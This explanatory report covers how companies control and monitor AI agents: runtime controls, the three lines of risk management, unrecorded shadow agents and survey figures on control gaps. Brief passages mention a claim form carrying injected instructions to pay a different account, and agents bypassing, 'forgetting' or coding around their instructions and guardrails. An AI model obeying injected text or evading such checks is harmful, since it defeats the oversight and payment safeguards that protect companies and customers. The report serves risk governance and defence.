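# AI agents without runtime controls in companies, and why risk teams have limited sight of them

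## AI agents, runtime controls and the three lines of risk management

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan steps, choose what to do next and act through tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, run payroll and settle insurance claims. An agent can change a record or send money when no one is watching, so a company that runs one needs a way to check or stop its actions as they happen. Someone outside the team running the agent also needs to know what it does. This is a job for risk management, which large companies commonly divide among three groups known as the three lines.

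### How an agent works

Definitions of AI agents differ in their details. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that no consensus definition exists. It instead describes common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a user's goal. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST emphasize acting with limited human supervision. Their project excludes systems that only look up documents to improve an answer.

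In practice, AI assistants and agents differ in who carries out the step. *Beyond the Black Box*, a paper from IBM Promontory, IBM's consultancy for financial firms, compares two requests. When an assistant is asked for a database query that finds high-risk transactions, it writes the query and an employee decides whether to run it. When an agent is asked to find yesterday's high-risk transactions and flag them, it writes the query, runs it on the live system and updates the records.

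An imaginary insurer has a claims agent that reads claim files, emails customers and makes 2,000 payments a day, round the clock, of up to $500 each. That is one payment every 43 seconds on average, and at most $1 million a day. Real insurers are not far from this. Allianz uses agents in Australia for food spoilage claims under AUD 500, and its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* puts the time from filing to the final human review at under five minutes. Insurance News reported that a person still makes the payout decision. For German pet insurance, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, though Allianz does not describe that system as an agent. The imaginary agent combines the two, making ordinary payments without a person's approval.

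Suppose a customer claims $180 for food that spoiled in a power cut. The work runs as a loop:

1. Ordinary software around the model sends it the claim, the insurer's instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces a plan: check the policy, check the outage, then pay or refer the claim to a person.
2. The model writes out a tool call, which is a single request to another system, here to read the customer's policy. The model cannot open the file itself. The surrounding software carries out the request.
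3. The result, a policy that covers spoiled food, goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses the next step on the strength of it.
4. Another tool call confirms the outage. The next one asks the payment system to send $180 to the account on file.
5. The payment system returns a confirmation, the model calls the email tool to tell the customer, and the task ends.

The agent might take different steps if it processed the same claim again. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call the sequence of steps an execution path and have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. They mainly argue that early results shape later steps, so a sequence can be harmful even when each step looks fine. For example, reading a customer database and sending an email outside the company are both routine, but doing one after the other may leak data.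 The claims agent has a similar weakness because it reads what customers write. A claim form can contain text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a request to pay a different account, and the agent may then act on it using valid permissions.

### What a runtime control does

A runtime control is a mechanism outside the model that operates while the agent is running. It intervenes between the model's written request and the payment system's response, or at least records what passes between them. It has five functions, and a company may have all, some or none of them.

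| Function | What it does with a claims payment |
|---|---|
| Record | Writes down the call, its time, its inputs, its result and which agent made it |
| Authorise | Decides at that moment whether this agent may make this payment now |
| Ask a person | Holds the payment until a claims handler approves or rejects it |
| Block | Refuses the payment, for instance a second one on the same claim |
| Stop | Halts the agent and cuts its access to the payment system |

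The decision in the second row is called execution-time authorisation. Containment means stopping an agent and cutting its access after it has acted wrongly. IMDA uses "runtime controls" more narrowly, for measures such as limits on how often an agent may call a tool, and treats human approval and logging as separate components. The wider sense, which includes both, is more useful for judging a company, because an agent is still poorly controlled if someone can block it but nobody can reconstruct what it did.

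One case study in the Singapore framework, a payroll agent run by the Hong Kong data privacy company Terminal 3, combines most of the functions. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits, blocks whatever falls outside them and logs the attempt. The description comes from the company itself, so it illustrates the design but is weak evidence of how well it performs.

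Recording prevents nothing by itself, but the other functions are hard to trust without it. An audit trail is a set of records complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did, when, and on whose authority. The insurer's bank statement shows that $180 left the account but not why, so it is not an audit trail. For each task, IBM Promontory would keep the original request, the plan, every tool call with its exact parameters and time, every result, and every hand-off between agents. Booth and colleagues add that each action should be traceable to a particular agent, and they ask how companies can tie the action to the person who authorised it. IBM Promontory also wants auditors to examine the model's reasoning, but IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did. Tool calls and results are therefore safer evidence.

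Asking a person to approve each action takes the most staff time, though it sounds like the strongest safeguard. Reviewing 2,000 payments a day at two minutes each would take 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for approval, but its framework also allows companies to require approval only above a set amount, and an insurer with this volume would have to do something similar. Tired reviewers also approve things without checking them properly. IMDA suggests monitoring reviewers for this, since one who almost never rejects anything, or who answers within seconds, may no longer be reviewing.

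### Why policies, tests and instructions are something else

Companies that run AI agents usually have rules for them, but many agents still run without runtime controls. A written policy that no claim may be paid twice binds the employees who read it, but an agent will follow it only if somebody builds the rule into software.

Testing before launch catches faults, and IMDA recommends extensive testing, repeated many times over varied data. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent which can take different paths on the same task has no single behaviour to verify. Rare faults are therefore easy to miss. If the claims agent mishandles one payment in 5,000, a test of 1,000 claims has about an 82% chance of showing nothing wrong. In live use, the same fault would turn up every two or three days. A test provides only point-in-time assurance, because it covers the agent with the model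 and data in place on the day of the test.

Instructions to the model look most like a control. If the insurer writes "never pay a claim twice" into the text the model receives at the start of every task, double payments will become rarer. Kaptein and colleagues accept this but don't count such instructions as enforcement, because nothing stops the model from ignoring them. IMDA similarly advises companies using OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, to enforce approvals through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction.

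Permissions are a borderline case. If the claims agent's account has no right to change a customer's bank details, the database will reject every attempt, outside the model and at the moment of the call. This is real enforcement, and it is why companies apply least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the access its task needs. But ordinary permissions cannot take account of earlier actions. The claims agent needs to read claims and make payments, and those two rights allow a duplicate payment as well as the proper one. Booth and colleagues also list as an open question how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent's task will require.

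Checks that developers build into the agent's own code are more contested. IMDA counts such guardrails as controls. Kaptein and colleagues call them self-regulation, partly because an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them. They admit that most agents now in companies lack that freedom, so this objection applies only to some systems. They also object that nobody can audit or update such a check independently of the agent, which applies more widely and is the objection that matters to a risk team. The paper offers an argument but no experiments, and two of its three authors, Kaptein and Khan, list a company, Kyvvu, as an affiliation. Kaptein and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of their own approach, which is that a constraint can push an agent onto another path that nobody anticipated.

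### The three lines

The three lines model describes who in an organisation takes risks, who monitors them and who checks that monitoring. It began as a practice in finance. *The Three Lines in 2026*, by the risk software seller Protecht, says the UK's financial regulator had noted by 2003 that many firms used "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, made the model widely known in 2013 and dropped "defence" from its name in 2020. The current version dates from 8 July 2026, when the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) replaced the earlier position paper.

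The first line is management and the business units, which own the risks of their work and design and operate the controls. The second line is made up of specialist functions that offer, in the IIA's new wording, "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, adds that these functions stay separate enough from the first line to notice patterns and emerging risks. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance on the whole arrangement and reports to the board so that management cannot pressure it.

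In a bank or insurer, the second line usually includes operational risk, which deals with losses from failed processes, people and systems, and compliance, which deals with laws and rules. It often also includes model risk management, which lists, validates and monitors quantitative models. "The risk function" generally means these teams, or the chief risk officer many of them report to. In the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a survey from late 2025, 72% of 3,235 internal audit and risk professionals said their organisation used the three lines model to divide second-line from third-line work. The IIA's own research foundation ran the survey, so companies that take the model seriously are probably over-represented. IANS Research's *How to Apply the Three Lines of Defense* (2025) describes organisations that commonly push ownership of a risk up to the second line, contrary to the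 model, because of internal politics.

The security team has no settled place in the three lines. The IIA's 2013 paper listed security among its examples of second-line functions. Marks complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the 2026 version gives no examples. He asks whether information security, which operates controls and also advises on them, belongs in the first line, the second or both. IMDA's illustration of who does what with agents has the same ambiguity, because cybersecurity teams set the baseline guardrails for others and also manage security measures themselves. The illustration covers leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but no independent risk function. A case study from PwC Singapore in the same framework does include a technology risk team, which assesses the use of an agent and advises on controls.

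Evidence that the security team can see an agent's activity is not evidence that the risk function can. A security team mostly looks for intruders, stolen credentials and leaking data. If the claims agent misreads a policy clause and overpays thousands of customers, it does so with its own valid credentials, and a security monitor may show nothing unusual. Information also has to reach the risk function from other teams. *First-Line Governance* (2026), a column from Arthur, which sells agent monitoring, describes teams that each build controls for their own agent, none of which feed into central reporting. Arthur has a commercial interest in this problem. The IIA has no such product to sell, and its briefing for boards, *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), makes the more general warning that company-wide risks become harder to detect when information stays in silos.

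### What each line should know about the claims agent

The head of claims owns the agent, and the claims department is its first line of risk management. The department should know what the agent may do, how much it has paid out today, which payments the controls blocked, and who can stop it outside office hours. The last is easy to neglect, but the agent makes about 5,250 payments, worth up to $2.6 million, between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. If the only person with authority to stop it has gone home, a fault that starts on Friday night will affect payments until Monday morning.

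The second line needs to know that the agent exists, even if it does not see every payment. An agent inventory serves this purpose by listing the company's current agents with their owners, purposes and access. An inventory of AI projects is less informative because one project can contain several agents. Allianz (2026) has more than 900 AI use cases on its internal register, and its Australian claims system, a single use case, contains seven agents. For the claims agent, operational risk should know the $1 million daily ceiling, which runtime controls are in force, how often they block a payment or refer it to a person, and when the underlying model changes. IBM Promontory recommends that the second line monitor such figures continuously, as well as validating the agent before launch. Totals matter because each loss may be too small for anyone to report. If 1% of payments are wrong, that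 is 20 a day, and together they could lose the company up to $3.65 million a year. The figures should come from records that the claims department cannot edit or select.

Internal audit should be able to pick a payment from months earlier and reconstruct it from the audit trail: the claim, the information the model was given, the check that allowed the payment, and the person whose authority the agent was using. It should also know whether anyone has tested the stop function on the live system and whether operational risk has been reading the figures it receives.

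## How agents enter a company without being recorded

An agent inventory contains only the agents that someone has reported or a tool has found, and companies have mostly relied on reporting. *Your Next AI Risk Is Inside the Systems You Trust the Most* (Lewis, 2026) describes the usual sequence for new technology: a business team requests it, IT assesses it, security reviews it, lawyers check the contract, and management decides whether to accept the risk. The imaginary insurer's claims agent would probably go through all of this because it needs a budget and a connection to the payment system, but a claims handler can build an agent to sort her inbox without either.

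A shadow agent is an agent in use that the security, IT or risk team has not approved or does not know about. Often it goes unreported because the person who started it didn't think of it as something to report, not because they were hiding it. Agents can go unrecorded in five main ways.

| Route | Who decides | Review it should pass | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineering team builds it | The product owner or lead engineer | Security, privacy and design review, plus model validation in a bank or insurer | Source code, a software account, cloud logs |
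| An employee builds it on a low-code platform | The employee | Approval by the platform's administrator, at least before sharing | An entry in the platform's registry, with actions sometimes under the maker's name |
| A vendor adds it to software the company already has | The vendor, then the administrator who leaves it on | A fresh review of the product | A notification email and a usage meter |
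| A developer installs a coding agent | The developer | Software approval for the device | A program on a laptop, with actions usually under the developer's name |
| A team abandons a pilot | Nobody | A retirement check | Working keys and accounts with no active owner |

### Agents that engineering teams build

This route has the most developed reviews. *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026) describes Microsoft's process, in which a team with a custom app fills in an intake form. Reviewers check the app's security, privacy, accessibility and compliance with the company's AI principles, and read the code when they need to. The IT department also sorts agents into four colours by risk. Green agents get automatic approval, amber ones wait for a review, and red ones need a special exception. Even under this process, yellow agents go live before their review is finished.

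Engineers can miss the review without meaning to, because an agent may start as something else. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, describes in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) how a quick internal script gains access to several systems and starts making decisions. At the imaginary insurer, a nightly script might copy claims into a reporting database. An engineer adds a language model to repair badly formatted records, and the model now chooses what to change in customers' files. The script passed its review years ago and the change looks like maintenance, so the engineer may not ask for a new review.

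The code, the account and the logs remain, but they may not identify an agent. Programs often authenticate with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. If three programs share one key, the claims database logs the same caller for all of them. BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), a short consultancy notice, lists shared keys as one reason companies struggle to tell which agent acted.

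### Agents that staff build on low-code platforms

A low-code platform lets people build software with little or no programming. Google launched one for agents, Workspace Studio, in December 2025. According to Google's *Now available* (2025), an employee describes a task in plain language and Google's Gemini model builds the agent. The agent can draw on email and documents, connect to outside products such as Salesforce, and send data to almost any external service. Employees can share an agent much as they would a document, and colleagues can then copy it. UC Today's *Is Google Workspace Studio's Rollout Already Ahead of Your Governance Policy?* (2026) puts the limit at 100 agents per user, so an insurer with 1,000 employees could in theory accumulate 100,000.

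An employee can build an agent only if an administrator's settings allow it. Google turned Workspace Studio on or off by default according to each company's existing preference for new products, which the company may have set long before anyone there was thinking about agents. Companies on the faster release track received the administrator settings at the same time as employees received the tool, while those on the slower track had up to three months between the two. Administrators could switch the whole product off for any group from the start. They gained control over which steps an agent may include only on 27 May 2026, with every step on by default (Google, *More granular admin controls for Workspace Studio steps and starters*, 2026).

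Low-code agents should be the easiest to list because they are all on one platform, but their actions are harder to trace. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents, the maker of an agent can connect a tool using her own login. According to Microsoft, the agent then signs in as the maker, no matter who is using it. Suppose a claims manager builds an agent that looks up payment records and shares the agent with 20 handlers. The handlers can now retrieve records that their own accounts could not open, and the payment system receives the manager's login every time.

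Microsoft lets agents use a stored login by default. A control that lets administrators forbid this was due for general release on 25 August 2026 and is off by default, according to a Microsoft notice republished by the IT company itelio. Microsoft warns that turning it on will cause agents that run on a schedule or in the background to fail, because without a stored login every tool call needs a person to be signed in. A company that wants unattended agents on this platform therefore has a reason to leave the control off.

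Microsoft's staff once built all their workflows and apps, tens of thousands of them, in one shared space. Microsoft's *Personal Developer Environments* describes how the IT department had replaced that space by April 2025. The platform now automatically creates a separate space for each employee the first time they build something, and the department has more than 100,000 of these spaces. Each has a named owner, and the department deletes any agent outside an approved space. Creating spaces automatically seems a sounder basis for an inventory than asking people to register what they make.

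The number of companies with low-code agents is less informative than it sounds. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) bases its headline figure on the company's own usage data and counts an agent as "active" if it had at least one interaction or run in 28 days. One employee trying out one live agent could put a large corporation in the 80%.

### Agent features inside software the company already has

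Atlassian sells Jira, which tracks work, and Confluence, which stores a company's internal documents. Atlassian's *Rovo FAQs* state that its AI product Rovo, which includes agents, activates automatically on all Standard, Premium and Enterprise cloud plans. The customer receives an email once Rovo has arrived, and it stays on unless an administrator blocks it. A company can therefore have Rovo without having decided to adopt it.

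By default, any employee could create new agents in Atlassian's Rovo. Administrators had asked from the beginning for a way to limit this, according to Atlassian's *IT'S HERE* (2025), and got it in August 2025. By then, a customer could have had agents for some time without being able to restrict who created them.

The review fails here because nothing triggers it. The insurer's security team and lawyers examined Jira when the company bought it, but Rovo needs no separate purchase, so no request reaches them. Lewis argues that compliance teams should therefore start from an inventory instead of organising their work around projects. He gives no data on how often companies miss these features, but the Atlassian pages show that features can arrive this way. Powers and colleagues describe how Microsoft's IT department keeps new outside apps disabled until they pass certification, procurement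 and governance checks. This rule catches new apps but could still miss a new feature in an app the company has already approved.

The email goes to the customer's software administrators, who may have no reason to forward it to operational risk. A bill may reach people beyond the administrators. Atlassian meters AI use by app and by user, and is due to start charging for use beyond a monthly allowance on 3 December 2026. A risk team could use this data to see where people are using AI, but not what any agent did.

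### Coding agents on employees' machines

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers a January 2026 survey in which half of the 228 IT and security professionals said their organisations used code-generation agents. Many companies approve these tools, but problems arise when a developer installs one without asking. This can be as simple as adding an extension to a code editor that IT approved years ago.

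A coding agent commonly works with whatever access the developer already has. If it changes the insurer's payment software, the code history may show an ordinary edit by that developer. On the laptop, security tools used to show the agent only as another running program. Microsoft has since added a list of local agents to Defender, its security product. It started with OpenClaw in May and now names more than 20 command-line tools, desktop apps and editor extensions that Defender can find on Windows machines (Microsoft, 2026).

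According to Microsoft's *Discover local AI agents*, Defender discovers only supported agents on devices the company has already enrolled, and this discovery produces no alerts. An agent on a contractor's own unenrolled laptop would therefore be missing from the company's list. Enrolment is meant to secure devices, so the devices left out are often where unapproved agents are most likely to turn up.

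Nobody has a good figure for how often employees use agents without their company's knowledge. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work, but according to the notes in its article, the number comes from a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals. They may have been estimating what other employees do, and those employees had reasons not to tell them.

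### Pilots that nobody shuts down

A trial agent needs access to real systems, so the team running it creates software accounts, keys and tokens. When the trial ends, the team leaves that access in place. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) describes organisations that create such credentials faster than they replace them. It is based on a survey paid for by Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing credentials. Suppose the insurer spent three weeks last spring testing an agent that summarised claim files. The agent's key may still open the claims database for anyone who finds it.

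Nobody gains from closing an abandoned pilot properly, whereas a launch has a sponsor who wants it to happen. The person who understood the pilot may also have left. Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, gave UC Today the example of a worker who sets up dozens of agents and then abruptly quits. The other routes make this worse, because a company that never recorded an agent's arrival has nothing to prompt its removal. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI* reports a survey for Oasis on software identities, in which 51% of organisations said they had no clear ownership or accountability.

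Microsoft said in November 2025 that its IT department deletes an employee's agents when that employee leaves. Powers and colleagues add that every agent must have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and that the department deletes agents with no owner. They relax the ownership requirement for the simplest agents, which use no files and take no actions, because little can go wrong if someone else takes one over. These rules handle departures well, but a pilot whose owner has lost interest and still works at the company needs a different trigger for retirement, such as a fixed expiry date on its key.

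### The Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security survey

The most widely quoted figures on unknown agents come from one online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the project and helped write the questions. The Alliance analyzed the responses.

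In the survey, 82% of respondents said they had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said it had happened more than once. They most often found them in these places:

- internal automation or scripting environments (51%)
- language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%)
- bought software with built-in automation (40%)
- workflows created by developers (40%)

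These match the first three routes fairly well. The published list has no separate entry for employees' machines, where coding agents run.

The Alliance headlined its press release with the claim that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but these enterprises had discovered the agents, which were therefore no longer unknown. They might all have dealt with the agents they found, and the other 18% might have found none because they never looked. Simko (2026), writing for Token in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, describes the question as covering any "AI agent or autonomous workflow", so some respondents may have counted scheduled scripts that don't use a language model.

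Yet 68% of respondents claimed high visibility of their agents. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of the sample must have given both answers. Simko calls this a confidence gap. It may be one, but if a security team has just bought a discovery tool, the tool will both uncover unknown agents and make the team more confident. The Alliance's article on shadow agents more usefully distinguishes knowing roughly what is running, which is enough for everyday support work, from being confident that the list is complete, which assurance requires. A respondent could truthfully claim the first while lacking the second. A risk team needs the second, but if it copies the security team's inventory, its own will have the same omissions.

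Sixty-five percent of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. The percentages for damage refer only to organisations that had an incident, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. The last column below converts them to shares of the whole sample.

| Effect of the incidents | Share of those with an incident | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 61% | About 40% |
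| Disruption to operations | 43% | About 28% |
| Incorrect or unintended actions in business processes | 41% | About 27% |
| Financial cost | 35% | About 23% |
| Delays to services | 31% | About 20% |

Simko writes that one in three enterprises reported financial losses, but the survey supports fewer than one in four. No respondent who had an incident reported zero material impact, which is strange because security teams routinely log harmless incidents. Perhaps respondents remembered only the damaging ones.

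Five days before it published the 65% figure, the Alliance had published another survey, this one for the agent security company Zenity. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 47% had experienced an agent incident in the past year. The most likely causes of the 18-point gap are differences in wording or in who answered. Incidents appear to be common among the companies these surveys reach, but neither number should be quoted as a rate for companies in general.

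*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) provides the answers on how companies manage agents, and Simko provides the figures for onboarding and continuous monitoring.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Review agents' permissions | 68% |
| Have clear guardrails setting agents' boundaries | 66% |
| Clearly document each agent's purpose | 59% |
| Have a defined process for creating or onboarding agents | 52% |
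| Have a formal process for retiring agents | 21% |
| Are highly confident that they fully retire agents | 19% |
| Monitor agents periodically | 59% |
| Monitor agents continuously | 16% |

The survey's most reliable result is probably that 21% of respondents reported a formal process for retiring agents. Security professionals should know whether their company has such a process, and they have little reason to deny having one. The figure is also far lower than those for permission reviews and onboarding, so a general tendency to exaggerate or complain would not explain it.

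Most respondents reported some human oversight of their agents. Some 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and require human review for riskier ones, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents fully autonomously. When an agent acts outside the scope its owner intended, 38% require human approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. A company can apply these controls only to agents it knows about. For example, it cannot hold an agent's payment for approval if it never connected the agent to an approval system.

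79% of respondents said controls that take context into account would be important or very important over the next two years. Their current priorities were risk management (29%), monitoring (28%) and permission control (19%). Token sells products in this area, and these answers are better evidence of demand for such products than of how exposed companies are.

### Microsoft's count of its own agents

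Microsoft reported in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, from March 2026, that it could see more than 500,000 agents across its own organisation. The most widely used agents handled research, coding, sales intelligence, customer triage and staff questions about human resources. The count came from Agent 365, a registry that the same announcement promoted at $15 per user per month.

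Most of these agents were doing very little. Together they gave employees about 65,000 responses a day, so at least 435,000 of them gave none on a typical day. Some may work in the background without producing anything Microsoft counts as a response. Still, the total of 500,000 agents mostly reflects how easy they are to create.

The count may include things that are not agents. The closest figure in the April slides by Powers and colleagues is "500k+ Enabled M365 apps & agents", next to a workforce of about 200,000 employees and 105,000 vendor staff. If this is the same count, it includes ordinary apps. According to the slides, Microsoft's simplest agents can only retrieve information, and the NIST project by Booth and colleagues would exclude many of those. Such totals depend heavily on how an agent is defined. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 58% of organisations put their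 number of agents between 1 and 100, and the Alliance noted confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

The growth is also hard to interpret. In November 2025, Microsoft had put the total at more than 100,000. The 400,000 agents added in the next four months could be new ones that employees created or old ones that the registry found, and the published figures don't separate the two. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that its tools gave it visibility it had lacked a year earlier, so even a company that makes agent software and has a large IT department had only a partial view of its own agents until recently.

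Even after the agents were found, Powers and colleagues still listed "partial blind spots" in risk detection in April 2026. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reported in August that administrators were using the registry to find agents that were ownerless, unused or duplicated, and that Microsoft considered its operating model unfinished. One product manager said the hardest part had been getting IT, security and business teams to meet weekly and decide from the same facts. By November, Microsoft was claiming more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 across organisations generally, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026), but a risk team cannot learn anything from that total about the agents its own registry has missed.

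### Estimating the agents nobody has found

A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by searching twice, with two different methods, and seeing how far the results overlap. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way and call it capture-recapture. The formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers found by each method, and m is the number found by both.

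All the numbers in this example are invented. The insurer's security team searches the login records for software accounts and finds 120 agents. Separately, department heads list the 90 agents they know of. Sixty agents appear on both lists.

1. The login search had already found 60 of the 90 agents on the department heads' list, so it seems to catch about two agents in three.
2. If 120 agents are two-thirds of the total, the total is 180. The formula gives the same answer: 120 × 90 / 60 = 180.
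3. The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents.
4. That leaves 180 − 150 = 30 agents that neither method found.

The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that an agent missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. Shadow agents tend to break this assumption. A coding agent on a developer's laptop uses the developer's login, so the search for software accounts misses it, and the department head has probably never heard of it either. Because such agents are on neither list, the overlap between the lists looks reassuringly large.

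The error can be serious. Suppose the insurer has 250 agents. Of these, 100 are easy to find, and the login search catches 90% of them while the department heads name 60%. The other 150 are hard to find, and each method catches 20% of them.

| | Easy agents (100) | Hard agents (150) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the login search | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Named by department heads | 60 | 30 | 90 |
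| Found by both | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Found by neither | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The insurer would get the same three counts as before and again estimate 180 agents, with 30 unseen. But 100 are actually unseen, and 96 of those are hard to detect. A further group of agents that neither method could detect, however large, would not change the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. An agent might be listed as "svc-claims-02" in the login records while the department head calls it the food spoilage assistant. If the team fails to match ten such pairs, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. Agents that appear or disappear between the two searches also distort the result, so the searches should cover the same dates. A team that has matched its lists carefully should treat 180 as a probable minimum and look next on the laptops and in the old pilot accounts that both methods were likely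 to miss.

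## What surveys find about controls on running agents

Surveys cover only the agents that respondents know about, so they mostly leave out shadow agents. Most public figures on controls for known agents come from six surveys. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, ran the most detailed one for Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents. The Cloud Security Alliance ran another for Zenity, and the software company Gravitee hired the polling firm Opinion Matters to run a third. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, runs its own series. The consultancy Deloitte and the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned far more people but asked less about specific controls.

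| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Cequence, a security vendor | 202 IT and security decision-makers at companies with 1,000 or more employees | Published August 2026 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity, an agent security vendor | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 |
| Gravitee | Gravitee, which sells agent management software | 750 technology executives in the US and UK | December 2025 |
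| VentureBeat | VentureBeat | 107 people at companies with more than 100 employees | June 2026, one of several waves |
| Deloitte | Deloitte, which sells consulting | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries | August and September 2025 |
| Vanson Bourne | Probably Avanade | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Published November 2026 |

Avanade, an IT consultancy, probably sponsored the Vanson Bourne survey, but this is an inference. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, quotes Avanade's chief executive without naming who paid. Avanade commissioned a survey from Vanson Bourne in 2024, and its *Mid-market organizations bullish about AI, expecting up to 4X returns* defines the mid-market as companies with revenues of $500 million to $5 billion, the same band used in the 2026 results.

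### The controls that companies report

EMA asked about several runtime controls and the inventories, identities and access rights those controls depend on. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers the answers on access, identity and containment. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* covers those on inventories, and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* covers those on authorisation. The table groups the answers by how much control they describe. EMA did not group them this way, and some could arguably go in a different column.

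| Control | Strongest answer | Partial or unenforced control | Little or no control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | 53% automated and central | 18% manual, 28% partial visibility | No separate figure |
| Access | 33% least privilege | 38% broad access, reviewed periodically | 11% full permissions of whoever deployed the agent, 9% no consistent process, 8% broad access rarely or never reviewed |
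| Agent identity | 55% require a unique identity and enforce it | 32% require one but do not enforce it consistently | 3% let agents share or inherit credentials |
| Authorisation | 34% decide when the agent attempts the action | 38% periodic policy reviews, 21% standing permissions | No separate figure |
| 30-day audit trail for one agent | Up to 54% can produce it easily and completely | 46% cannot, including any that have no records | No separate figure |
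| Detection and containment | 32% automatic, within minutes | 55% within hours, with manual steps | 8% at a scheduled review, 4% only after measurable impact |

The 34% figure for execution-time authorisation comes closest to measuring whether anything checks an agent as it acts. Suppose the imaginary insurer relies on quarterly policy reviews, in which someone confirms that the claims agent still needs the right to make payments. If the agent pays the same claim twice between reviews, no one decides whether the second payment should go ahead.

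Slow containment matters more for agents than for most software because agents act so often. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), is consistent with EMA's. In it, 58% of respondents said detecting and responding to agent incidents took five hours or longer. In five hours, the claims agent would make about 417 payments, worth up to $208,000.

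In EMA's survey, the 28% of companies with only partial visibility of their agents are a better estimate of how many lack a usable inventory than the 47% reported in the press. Press coverage says that 47% cannot reliably inventory their agents, but this counts every company without an automated central inventory, including the 18% that keep a manual one. A manual list goes out of date easily, but 43% of the companies run between six and 20 agents, and a careful person can keep track of eight in a spreadsheet.

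The 46% figure on audit trails also depends on the question's wording. EMA asked whether companies could "easily and completely" produce a record of one agent's actions over 30 days. A company with no logs should answer no, but so should a company whose full logs are spread across four systems and take an engineer two days to combine. The figure does not distinguish between the two, although an auditor could eventually reconstruct a payment at the second company and not at the first.

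Only the identity question clearly distinguishes a missing rule from an unenforced one, and there unenforced rules are far more common (32% against 3%). Rules for connecting agents to outside tools may have a similar weakness. Many agents make these connections through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to SecureWorld, 14% of companies allow such connections without restriction. Dasher (2026) reports for Cequence in *Agents Without Guardrails* that another 56% limit them to an approved list. Only 49% of that group, or about 28% of the whole sample, have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits the list.

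Cequence's publicity contrasted what respondents believed with what they did. Ninety-four percent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% applied least privilege, so at least 61% were confident without applying it. But the 94% combines 48.5% who were "very confident" with 45.5% who were "somewhat confident", and "somewhat confident" is a reasonable answer from someone whose company reviews broad access every few months. Respondents who were very confident but did not apply least privilege could make up as little as 16% of the sample.

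Randolph Barr, Cequence's chief information security officer, has a plausible explanation for the rest. He told SecureWorld that this kind of confidence usually reflects compliance. In his account, the company has a policy, staff click through a workflow that tells them what not to do, and everyone assumes that following the process makes the agent safe.

EMA's published answers include little about human approval. Vanson Bourne asked managers about it for five kinds of AI. For chatbots and virtual agents, 59% said the systems their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes with no human approval. The figures for the other kinds ranged from 54% to 56%. The question combines two very different situations. An agent that acts "within defined rules" may have strict software limits on every payment, so the 59% does not measure the share of companies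 without controls. The five kinds also include predictive analytics and older process automation, which are mostly not agents.

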